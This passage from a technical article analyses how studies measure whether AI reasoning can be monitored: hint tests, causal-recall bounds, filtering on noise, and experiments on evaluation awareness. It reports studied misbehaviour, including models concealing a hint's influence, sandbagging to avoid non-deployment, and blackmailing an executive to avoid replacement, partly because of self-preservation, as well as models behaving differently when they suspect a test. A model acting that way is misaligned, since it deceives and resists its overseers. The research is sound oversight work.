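The previous section focused on cases where the later choice is the same in both arms. A common test of written reasoning instead needs cases where the intervention changes the model's answer.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers want to read it to catch a model that is cheating or hiding something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answer. But this works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, which researchers usually test by planting an influence themselves.

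### The hint test

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that the answer is (B).
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to (B).
4. Check whether the reasoning in the second run reveals that the hint mattered.

The third step makes sense because a model that would have chosen (B) anyway may be honest in not mentioning the hint. But anything that changes how often the model switches to the hinted answer also changes which questions are counted.

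Suppose a developer wants to know whether training makes a model more open about using hints. The developer tests it on 1,000 questions where it never picks the hinted answer without the hint. On 300 of them, the model is unsure of the answer. It follows the hint both before and after training, and admits this 80% of the time in both cases. On another 300, the model has a good answer of its own. Before training it follows the hint anyway but admits this only 30% of the time, and after training it ignores the hint. On the remaining 400, it never follows the hint, before or after training.

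| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model follows the hint | 600 | 300 |
| Follows the hint and admits it | 330 | 240 |
| Follows the hint silently | 270 | 60 |
| Admits it, among questions where it follows the hint | 55% | 80% |
| Follows the hint silently, among all questions | 27% | 6% |

The usual score rises by 25 points, although the model has not become more open on any question. If training had instead stopped the model following hints on the questions where it was unsure, the score would have fallen from 55% to 30%, even though silent hint-following would have fallen from 27% to 21%. The composite outcome in the last row of the table doesn't have this problem, but it combines how often the model follows hints with how openly it does so.

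Models differ greatly in how often they follow hints. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in text with models that reason in internal states nobody can read directly, using the correct answer as the hint. On school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the hint was present, so it hardly showed the hint-following that the test was meant to detect. On common-sense questions, another model's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 86.4% with the hint.

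Ferreira and colleagues worried that differences in hint-following would distort the comparison, so they trained the models further to follow hints. Accuracy with the hint then exceeded 90% for every model. They also saved copies of each model during this training, which let them compare kinds of model across a range of hint-following rates. This is a sensible remedy, but the results describe models altered for the test. The models are also still scored on different questions, because each is scored only on questions it gets wrong without the hint, and these vary by model.

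### When one run can't show what caused an answer

The four-step test treats a changed answer as proof that the hint worked. That is reasonable for a deterministic model, but not for one that samples its output. Suppose the hint points to (B), and the model picks (B) 30% of the time with or without it. If a researcher runs the model once without the hint and once with it, the answer will change to (B) by chance in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases. The hint didn't cause those changes, so its absence from the reasoning is correct, but the researcher will count it as concealment.

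Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, therefore run each question many times in each arm and compare rates. They also replace the researcher who reads the reasoning with a monitor, usually another language model, which judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In the arm without the hint, they falsely tell the monitor that the model received one, so that the monitor gets the same instructions in both arms.

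Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 30% of rollouts without the hint and 60% with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 30 of the 60 hinted answers in every 100 rollouts, or half of them. In general, write p₀ and p₁ for the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint can have caused is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Nobody can tell which of the 60 answers these are, so Guan and colleagues score the monitor as if it flagged as many of them as its flag rate allows. The score, which they call minimal-criterion sensitivity, is q/R, capped at 1, where q is the share of hinted answers in the hint arm that the monitor flags. In the example R is 0.5, so a monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers scores 1.

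A monitor could also do well by flagging everything, so they multiply the sensitivity by a number that falls when the monitor wrongly flags transcripts from the arm without the hint, or transcripts where the model saw the hint and chose another answer. They also wrote transcripts by hand in which a model mentions the hint but gives the hinted answer for unrelated reasons, and their monitors rarely flagged these.

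The rule is very lenient when the hint has little effect. If the rate of hinted answers rises only from 30% to 31%, R is 1/31, and a monitor that flags one hinted answer in 31 has perfect sensitivity.

The hint may also influence an answer without changing it. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model facing four options follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. It picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint plays a part in 80 of every 85 such answers, but R implies only that it caused at least 60 of them. If the model would have guessed the hinted option anyway, following the hint doesn't change the answer. A researcher interested in every influence on the reasoning, not just those that change the answer, needs a different measure.

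### Bounds on causal recall

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines causal recall as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. An answer is hint-caused if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint but would not have given it without the hint. These rollouts form a principal stratum, so membership depends on how one matches rollouts across the arms with and without the hint. The observed rates still bound causal recall.

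In the example, 100 rollouts with the hint produce 60 hinted answers, and the monitor flags 36. Suppose the hint caused 30 of the 60, and the model would have given the other 30 anyway. At best, the monitor flagged all 30 hint-caused answers and 6 of the others, so its causal recall is 100%. At worst, it flagged all 30 of the others and only 6 of the hint-caused answers, so its causal recall is 20%.

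The hint could also have caused more than 30, if it sometimes put the model off an answer it would otherwise have given. Fu and colleagues show that this can't widen the range:

1. Let a be the share of rollouts in which the hint causes the hinted answer, and b the share in which it prevents it. Then p₁ − p₀ = a − b, so a is at least p₁ − p₀.
2. Hint-caused answers therefore make up a share π = a/p₁ of the hinted answers, and π is at least R.
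3. The overall flagging rate is a weighted average: q = π × causal recall + (1 − π) × the flagging rate among the other hinted answers.
4. That last rate lies between 0 and 1, so causal recall lies between 1 − (1 − q)/π and q/π.
5. The range is widest when π is as small as possible. Setting π = R gives bounds of 1 − (1 − q)/R and q/R, cut off at 0 and 1.

The upper bound is minimal-criterion sensitivity, so a perfect score means only that the data don't rule out perfect detection. The argument doesn't assume monotonicity. Fu and colleagues also prove that every value between the bounds is compatible with the observed rates, so more rollouts won't narrow the range.

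The range narrows when the model seldom gives the hinted answer without the hint. Throughout the table below, the hinted answer appears in 60% of rollouts with the hint, and the monitor flags 60% of those.

| Hinted answer without the hint | R | Lowest causal recall | Highest causal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.83 | 52% | 72% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0% | 100% |

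This supports advice from Guan and colleagues, who suggest open-ended questions instead of multiple choice because a model is then less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Fu and colleagues report that a research note by OpenAI researchers Guan, Xie and Baker, released on 20 October 2026, derives equivalent bounds. Fu and colleagues say they found their own bounds independently and had published code for the lower bound on 14 October.

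### When the bounds move apart

Fu and colleagues used the bounds to judge whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained three models in three ways and tested them on 12 tasks, using three other models as monitors. The tasks included answer hints, extra evidence, requests to underperform and incentives to deceive. To get a score for each bound, they multiplied it by the share of non-target answers in the intervention arm that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

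The average upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the average lower-bound score rose in 26. On individual tasks, however, the two bounds could move in opposite directions. In one training method, a copy of the original model with extra guidance graded the model's own text word by word. After this training, Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score on logic questions with hints rose from 52.25 to 64.70, while its lower-bound score fell from 37.84 to 31.62. This widened the range between the bounds from about 14 points to 33. A researcher who reported only the upper bound, minimal-criterion sensitivity, would have reported a clear improvement.

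A fall in R alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a monitor flags half of the hinted answers both before and after training, but the model learns to solve more questions unaided, so R falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The upper bound then rises from 56% to 67%, and the lower bound falls from 44% to 33%.

Causal recall can fall even when both bounds rise. If the range moved from 20–60% to 30–70%, for example, causal recall could have dropped from 55% to 35%. Fu and colleagues therefore describe their gains as better *measured* monitorability and do not claim that causal recall has improved.

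One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to interpret a single transcript. A model plays a product manager whose VPN app is marketed as privacy-friendly but secretly collects user data. The added text is a warning that downloads may suffer unless the manager promotes privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B rejected this pressure in its reasoning, then promoted privacy anyway. Two monitors never flagged the response, and the third flagged it once in four tries. After each kind of training, the model's reasoning linked the choice to the pressure, and every monitor flagged the response every time. The trained reasoning is more explicit, but a model might well promote privacy for an app marketed this way even without the warning. If so, the monitors were right not to flag the original response.

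### Keeping effects that are only noise

So far p₀ and p₁ have been known exactly. In practice researchers estimate them from a few dozen rollouts, which creates another selection problem. If a hint doesn't make the hinted answer more common, R has nothing to measure, so Guan and colleagues scored only questions where the estimated effect was positive. OpenAI later found that this rule kept many questions where the hint had no effect (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

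The evaluation uses 30 rollouts per arm. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 30% of the time with or without the hint. The estimated effect then has a standard error of about 12 percentage points and is positive on about 44% of such questions. Only those questions are kept, and on them the hint appears to raise the rate by roughly 10 points. Under the scoring rule, the monitor should therefore flag nearly a third of the hinted answers, although the hint had no effect. A monitor that correctly flags none of them gets a sensitivity of zero, and the model's reasoning appears to conceal the hint's influence.

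Keeping only questions whose estimated effect is large compared with its standard error removes most of the null cases but exaggerates the effects that remain. Guan and colleagues use a threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With 30 rollouts per arm and rates like those in the example, an estimate has to reach roughly 20 points to pass. A question with a true effect of 10 points therefore passes only when chance makes the estimate about twice that size. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and here it also inflates R.

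Their solution is to use different rollouts for choosing questions and for scoring them:

1. Split each question's rollouts at random, putting 60% of each arm (18 of the 30) in one part and 40% (12 of the 30) in the other.
2. Keep the question if the estimated effect in the larger part exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. Calculate the monitor's score from the smaller part.
4. Average the scores over the questions kept, and report nothing if fewer than 10% of questions qualify.

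Luck in the first part can still let a question through, but it can't inflate the estimate in the second, because the two parts share no rollouts. This is a clear improvement, but some selection on noise remains, because the score is undefined unless the estimate in the second part is positive. The procedure also misses real effects. In the earlier example, where the hint raises the rate from 30% to 60%, 18 rollouts per arm give a threshold of about 31 points, so a question with a true effect of 30 points passes only about half the time. The questions that pass are mostly ones where the hint has a very large effect.

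Fu and colleagues ran only eight rollouts per arm and kept questions with any positive estimate in both the original and the trained model. If the true rate were 30% in both arms, the estimate for one model would still be positive about 39% of the time by chance, so some of the questions they scored are probably null cases.

### An apparent fall during training

This kind of selection produced a false alarm at OpenAI. One OpenAI test measures sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on questions about dangerous weapons. In the intervention arm, the prompt warns the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of the subject, and gives it access to a wrong answer. The model is sandbagging if it answers incorrectly because of the warning.

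During a long reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, the monitorability score on this test appeared to drop in the later stages. The model seems mostly to have been making ordinary mistakes, which involve no plan to sandbag for a monitor to find. The drop would be worrying if the model had kept sandbagging and learned to leave it out of its reasoning, but the average effect of the warning fell towards zero over the same period. Guan and colleagues read transcripts from before and after the drop and found that many of the later wrong answers came from questions where the warning made little difference, and often weren't the wrong answer supplied in the prompt.

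From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of questions passed the split-sample filter, so the corrected test gave no score for that part of the run. Training had changed how often the model sandbagged, and the old score had shifted from measuring real sandbagging to measuring noise. The score alone didn't reveal this change. The correction removes the evidence that sandbagging became harder to detect, but it doesn't establish that any remaining sandbagging was still easy to detect.

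These errors also matter outside research. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

### Different questions for every model

Stricter filtering leaves fewer questions. In August 2026, outside researchers ran the hint test with split-sample filtering on three small reasoning models. On average, only 19–24% of 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, qualified, depending on the model. On 500 problems from MATH, an easier collection, the share was 3–5%, too low to report under OpenAI's 10% rule. The filter was also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the rollouts, only 7 to 15 of the AIME problems qualified every time, depending on the model.

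The problems that qualify also differ between models, because hints change each model's answers on different problems. Two models given "the AIME hint test" are therefore scored on different sets of problems. If one scores higher, it may be more likely to disclose hints in its reasoning, or the hints may have worked on problems where any model would disclose them.

One remedy is to compare two models only on questions that qualify for both. Fu and colleagues do this within each task when they compare a model before and after training. The comparison is then fair for those questions, but they may be few and unusual.

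A whole task can still drop out of the average. The published averages for Qwen3.5-4B, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, cover eleven tasks before reinforcement learning and eleven after, but only ten are the same. Sandbagging on mathematics had a usable score only before training, and a task about judgement had one only after. The published upper-bound average rises by 7.9 points and the lower-bound average by 13.7. On the ten shared tasks, the gains are 6.2 and 10.4. Scores still improve on those tasks, with the range moving from 71–76 to 81–82, but part of the published gain comes from the change of tasks. Such a change can also understate a gain. For Qwen3.5-9B, one published gain of 0.01 points becomes 1.7 when a task scored only before training is left out.

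Another option is to measure the rate of missed hint-caused answers, which is defined for every question. In the running example, the monitor leaves 24 of the 60 hinted answers unflagged, so it misses at most 24 hint-caused answers in 100 rollouts. In general, the rate is at most p₁(1 − q), and at least p₁ − p₀ − p₁q if that is positive. A developer can average both limits over all questions, including those where the hint does nothing, without first deciding which effects are real. The upper limit can be far too high when the model often gives the hinted answer without the hint. It also falls if the model follows fewer hints, which is appropriate for a measure of risk but not for a measure of openness.

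### Scoring only correct answers

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found that some analyses of written reasoning keep a question only if the model answers it correctly. Others keep only answers that are the same with and without written reasoning, or only answers that change to match a hint. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare these rules, so the review doesn't show how common each rule is. The rules can conflict. If a hint is wrong, every answer that changes to match it is also wrong, so keeping only correct answers discards all the cases a hint test needs.

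To measure what the correct-answers rule does, Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic tasks made of linked steps. Each model first solved the original task. In a separate run it solved a version with one intermediate value changed, and a program worked out what the new answer should be. Let C be 1 if the model gets the original right, and A be 1 if it gives the right new answer after the change, which they call compliance. Over all tasks, average compliance is E[A]. Among tasks the model originally got right, it is E[AC]/E[C]. The gap between them is

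E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

This follows from algebra alone, without causal assumptions. The gap is zero if compliance and correctness are uncorrelated, or if the model gets everything right, so that the rule removes nothing. Otherwise, the gap has the same sign as the covariance between compliance and correctness, and for a given covariance it grows as accuracy falls.

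Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right and complies on 80%. On the hard half, it gets 30% right and complies on 40%. Suppose also that correctness and compliance are unrelated within each half. Overall accuracy and compliance are then both 60%. The model is both correct and compliant on 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 42% of tasks, so compliance among correct answers is 42/60 = 70%, which is 10 points above the overall rate. The covariance between correctness and compliance is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06, and dividing it by the accuracy of 0.6 gives the same 10-point gap.

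The change to the task can't have affected C, because the model solved the original separately. The 70% is therefore a valid figure for the tasks this model gets right, but comparing it across models or stages of training can mislead. If training raises accuracy on the hard tasks from 30% to 90% without changing compliance on either easy or hard tasks, compliance among correct answers falls from 70% to 60%. A developer might conclude that the model had become less faithful to its reasoning, when the drop came entirely from its improvement at arithmetic.

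Pan and Pan found a positive gap in all four models that made mistakes on the original tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, correct answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
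| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest compliance over all tasks but ranks third when only correct answers count. The differences between the top three models are small for samples of this size, so their true order is uncertain under both scoring methods. But counting only correct answers raises compliance most for the two least accurate models, enough to change the ranking.

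Difficulty explains part of the gap on GLM-5.3. Tasks with fewer steps that could be changed were easier to get right and had higher compliance. When Pan and Pan grouped tasks by the number of such steps, differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of the covariance, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. They could not attribute the other 4.2 points. The 42.8% is only descriptive, and its interval runs from about 27% to 69%. Another measure of difficulty accounted for 26.6%.

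They had also suspected that some models reach correct answers by a shortcut that bypasses the written steps. Such a model would get the original task right but fail when a step changed. Their detector found no shortcuts in the main runs, though it couldn't detect a model that silently used a correct clue. The main analysis also counted missing or unreadable replies as non-compliant. Dropping these replies shrank all four gaps, but each stayed positive.

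Pan and Pan recommend scoring every run, right or wrong, whenever the correct response to an edit is known. In arithmetic, a program can compute that response. Most questions in ordinary language have no single correct answer after an edit, so evaluators may be able to score only some of those runs, and they need to report which ones.

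## Setting the later choice instead of observing it

A developer who can set the model's choice doesn't have to work out afterwards which choices to compare. In the running example, suppose the developer requires an answer to every question, and the model gets 5% of the 200 obscure ones right. In both arms, it then answers 360 easy questions, 80 hard ones and 10 obscure ones correctly. Accuracy is 45% in each arm, so the cautious line has no effect on accuracy when the model can't decline.

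This zero is a controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)], where the experimenter sets the choice to the same value s in both arms. Each value of the choice has its own effect. The effect with the choice set to declining is also zero here, but only because a model that declines everything gets nothing right.

### Direct and indirect effects

The line's total effect is −8 points, and a developer may want to know how much of that comes from declining. Controlled effects can't settle this in general, because subtracting one from the total effect doesn't leave the effect of the choice. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and Exchangeability for Direct and Indirect Effects*, and Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, work with quantities that do add up:

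- The natural direct effect, E[Y(1, S(0)) − Y(0, S(0))], adds the intervention but leaves each case's choice as it would have been without it.
- The natural indirect effect, E[Y(1, S(1)) − Y(1, S(0))], keeps the intervention in place and changes only the choice.

Y(1, S(0)) appears in both with opposite signs, so their sum is the total effect.

The definitions give different results only if the line also changes the answers. Suppose the line makes the model check its first guess, so that if forced to answer, it would get 30% of the hard questions right instead of 20%, and 20% of the obscure ones instead of 5%.

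| Effect | Questions that get an answer | Original example | If the line also improves guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Whichever the model chooses in each arm | −8 | −8 |
| Controlled direct | All 1,000, in both arms | 0 | +7 |
| Natural direct | The 800 it answers without the line, in both arms | 0 | +4 |
| Natural indirect | 800, then 400, with the line present both times | −8 | −12 |

The controlled effect is larger than the natural direct effect because it includes better guesses on the obscure questions, which the model doesn't answer in either arm. A developer who plans to forbid declining needs the controlled effect, +7, but explaining the fall of 8 points takes the natural direct effect of +4 and the indirect effect of −12. That split depends on which arm's choices we hold fixed. If we fix them at what they would be *with* the line, the direct effect is 0, because the model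 declines every question on which checking would have helped, and the indirect effect is −8.

In a trial on people, nobody can observe Y(1, S(0)), because a patient can't take a drug and also react as if they hadn't. Estimating it takes strong assumptions, usually including that nothing the treatment changes affects both the choice and the outcome. With a deterministic model, the developer can produce it by listing the questions the model answers without the line, then adding the line and requiring the model to answer exactly those questions. With a sampled model, the developer can require an answer to each question at random, with the same probability that the model answers it without the line. This gives a slightly different quantity, because the random draw ignores any tendency to decline in the rollouts where the model was about to be wrong.

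Macar and colleagues ran an experiment of this type. They moved reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one, so the hint could affect the answer only through the text. The rate of hinted answers rose gradually as they pasted in more sentences, and usually no single sentence produced a jump. The result shows how a hint can work, but it is not an average indirect effect, because they chose 40 questions on which the hint had raised the rate by at least 10 points. For each question, they also hand-picked a transcript that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

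Separable effects avoid the mixture of two arms by splitting the intervention. The cautious line might have two parts, "check your first guess" and "decline if you are still unsure", which the developer can test in four arms: neither part, each part alone, and both. The separable direct effect is the effect of the checking part with the declining part held fixed, and the separable indirect effect is the effect of the declining part with the checking part held fixed. In medicine the parts are often hypothetical, such as a cigarette without nicotine, but a prompt is easy to split. In the version of the example where checking helps, the checking part alone would raise accuracy from 44% to 48%, and adding the declining part would lower it to 36%, matching the natural effects. This assumes that being told to check doesn't itself make the model decline. If it does, the developer can still measure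 what each part does, but those effects no longer separate declining from everything else.

### Does a model behave better because it says it is being tested?

In a widely used scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025), a model handles a company's email, which reveals that the model is about to be replaced and that an executive called Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Less frequent blackmail in those runs would not by itself show that the models behave well because they think someone is watching, or that they would behave worse in real use.

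The remark is now the suspected cause, but no experimenter assigned which runs would contain it. Suppose that in half of 1,000 runs the model begins by treating the emails as a puzzle someone has set, and in the other half it takes them at face value. In the first half it mentions a test 80% of the time and blackmails 10% of the time. In the second half it mentions a test 20% of the time and blackmails 50% of the time. Suppose too that the remark has no effect on whether the model blackmails. The model then blackmails in 90 of the 500 runs that mention a test (18%) and 210 of the 500 that don't (42%). An experimenter who inserted the remark into every run, or removed it from every run, would find a blackmail rate of 30% either way.

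The model may also choose its action first and then describe the situation to fit. The prompt also affects how often the remark appears. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models tested on scenarios of this kind almost never made the remark, and that removing the system prompt's instructions to reflect eliminated awareness even in capable models.

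Estimating a choice's effect from observed choices can give the wrong sign. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether longer reasoning helps on problems where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Instructing capable models to reason made them perform worse, but models performed better when they wrote more steps. Using the instruction as an instrument for the number of steps gave a negative estimated effect per step. That estimate assumes that the instruction affects answers only through the number of steps, which is questionable because it could also change what kind of steps a model takes. The comparison between assigned conditions doesn't need this assumption.

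#### Telling the model that it is being tested

The easiest thing to set is what the prompt tells the model. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, reports an experiment that began each prompt with a note saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all the models, the note reduced bias and made the models mention evaluation more often. Rollouts that mentioned evaluation also showed "somewhat lower" bias than those that didn't, but this observed difference looked smaller than the note's effect. That could easily happen if the note also influences rollouts that never mention evaluation.

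Telling a model the opposite has had less effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the blackmail scenario with a Qwen model trained to accept facts stated in its prompt. With no added fact, the model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. When told that the mailbox was a live corporate account, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. But this model rarely suspected a test to begin with (5 of 120 runs), so the statement had little suspicion to remove.

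These experiments measure the effect of being told something. That effect can run through the model's reasoning, or bypass it.

#### Writing the remark into the reasoning

To isolate the effect of the remark, an experimenter has to change the reasoning itself. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open-weight reasoning models on four sets of 500 items, covering harmful requests, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They used Cohen's ω to measure how far the distribution of answers moved. By convention, an ω of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. If two answers are equally common at first, an ω of 0.1 corresponds to a shift from 50% to 55%. For a rare answer, a shift of far fewer percentage points gives the same ω.

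| How the remark varied | Comparison | Shift, pooled over models |
|---|---|---|
| The model made it or didn't | Ten runs per item, split by whether the remark appears | At most 3.7 points (ω up to 0.31) |
| Inserted a third of the way through | A remark about testing against an unrelated reflective remark | ω up to 0.06 |
| Inserted at the very start | The same | On political items, 11.3 points towards noncommittal answers (ω = 0.27) |
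| Removed | Resampling until no remark appears, against resampling after the remark | ω up to 0.12 |

The unrelated remark is a good control because any interruption might disturb a model's reasoning. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models commit to an answer early and mention the test afterwards, which would explain why the same remark has more effect at the start. Some models shifted more than the pooled figures show, because shifts in different directions partly cancelled out. On the political items, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that moved became noncommittal.

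Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, they found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Their causal evidence comes from one model, Kimi K2.5, whose reasoning they edited on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests about national security and public safety. The model refused more of these requests when its reasoning mentioned a test.

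The disagreement more likely comes from the requests than from the choice of model, because Kimi K2.5 was also one of the eight. Knecht and colleagues used harmful requests without jailbreaks, and the models seldom behaved harmfully anyway, so a remark about testing could do little to make them safer. Every model except Qwen3-32b barely changed its behavior (ω below 0.08). On adversarial requests that a model sometimes grants, the same remark could lead it to refuse.

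The wording may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. With Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, compliance was 24 to 46 points higher after the first kind. This gap is only observed, so it has the problem described above, but a model would plausibly respond in whatever way passes the test it has identified. Knecht and colleagues inserted a few general-purpose sentences, which might average over such opposing reactions or trigger neither.

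Part of the result in the table's first row may also come from the counting method, which took one majority vote over each item's runs with the remark and another over its runs without it. If a model refuses an item in 60% of runs without the remark and 90% with it, both majorities are refusals, so the shift isn't counted. This affects only the observed comparison, not the insertions.

#### Removing the remark without removing the suspicion

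A model might act on a suspicion that it never writes down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code more often when a task looks like an evaluation. The type hints are a sign of awareness that doesn't depend on the model mentioning it. In their main model, resampling the reasoning eliminated every detected mention of evaluation, but the model still used type hints 7 points more often in evaluations than in deployment. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

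So a small effect of the remark doesn't show that suspicion has a small effect. The remark may also be a poor sign of suspicion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models they tested, the best probe did this clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness in the text, and the probe's score only weakly predicted which responses did (the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19).

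Some experimenters therefore change the activations directly. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a test in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned evaluation much less often and misbehaved more. That fits the idea that suspicion was restraining it, but the suppressed features might also have supported good behaviour directly.

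Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found neurons whose activity differs between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, and held each neuron at its average level in the rest of the reasoning. Without this intervention, 12.6% to 51.8% of runs mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed cut that share to at most 1.4%. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell.

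The intervention could lower refusals by removing the remark about a test from the text, by weakening an unstated suspicion, or by acting directly on refusal. To check whether the remark was responsible, Feng and colleagues looked at questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. On these questions, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. The questions resemble a principal stratum because the remark is absent in both arms, so removing it can't explain the fall.

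They then split the intervention, much as separable effects require. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. A second version of the intervention made the same change to the neurons' output except along that direction. The difference between the two versions accounted for 48–57% of the fall in refusals. They attributed 4–10% to the missing remark, though the intervals for this share include zero. They attributed the remaining 39–47% to unstated suspicion and other internal changes.

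The last two shares are less certain than the first. Feng and colleagues estimated them by dividing the rollouts by whether the *unmodified* model had mentioned a test, then measuring how far refusals fell in each group under the second version. But the rollouts that mentioned a test may also have been the ones already heading for a refusal. If so, the model would refuse less often in fresh rollouts on the same questions even if the intervention did nothing, and more often in fresh rollouts on the other questions. Reusing the random seeds doesn't prevent this once the texts diverge. The error would overstate the share due to the remark and understate the share due to suspicion. The finding that the remark explains little therefore still holds, but suspicion may explain more than the 39–47% they treat as its upper limit.

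### Resampling from a chosen point

The same approach can test any sentence in a model's reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance as follows:

1. Take a finished rollout and cut it off just before the sentence.
2. Sample 100 continuations from there, each of which begins with a new sentence.
3. Sample 100 more with the original sentence in place.
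4. From the first set, keep only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, as judged by a program that compares sentences numerically.
5. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is an answer's probability with a different sentence and q is its probability with the original. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, but it doesn't show which answer the sentence makes more likely.

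The fourth step is necessary because a model often writes much the same sentence again, and comparing a sentence with its own paraphrase would make any sentence look unimportant. However, this step makes the method work poorly where the model has only one natural way to continue. If 95 of 100 new sentences repeat the original, the estimate depends on five unusual continuations.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 transcripts from a small reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. But calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately.

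Resampling and forced answers set different things, so they can disagree about which step matters. Resampling gives the total effect of a sentence, including everything it leads the model to write later, while a forced answer shows only what the model could say if it had to stop. Suppose a model picks the right formula early and almost always completes the calculation correctly. If forced to answer right after choosing the formula, it will probably be wrong, so the choice looks unimportant and the calculation decisive. The choice looks decisive if the model is allowed to continue, because it will nearly always reach the right answer.

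#### Ideas that come back

A deleted idea often returns a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stops returning, and call this count the idea's resilience. They also recalculate a sentence's importance using only continuations that contain nothing similar to it anywhere.

They applied both measures to the blackmail scenario, with four reasoning models and 20 transcripts per model that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes before other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their importance was also tiny, between 0.001 and 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if there were only two outcomes and they were about equally likely. Sentences that set out a plan were more important.

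Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is mostly rationalization and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. This is convincing for the written sentences, but a tendency towards self-preservation could still have shaped the plan without appearing in words, just as a model may still suspect it is being tested after a remark about testing is removed. The result is also limited to runs that ended in blackmail, since all the transcripts did. A sentence about survival might matter more in a run where the model was still hesitating.

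### Inserted text and text the model would have written

Forcing a choice may create a different event from the one the experimenter wanted to study. A model that writes "this is probably a test" on its own has detected something suspicious. If an experimenter inserts that sentence, the model may have detected nothing, and may ignore or contradict it. The same concern applies to guesses the model gives because it can't decline.

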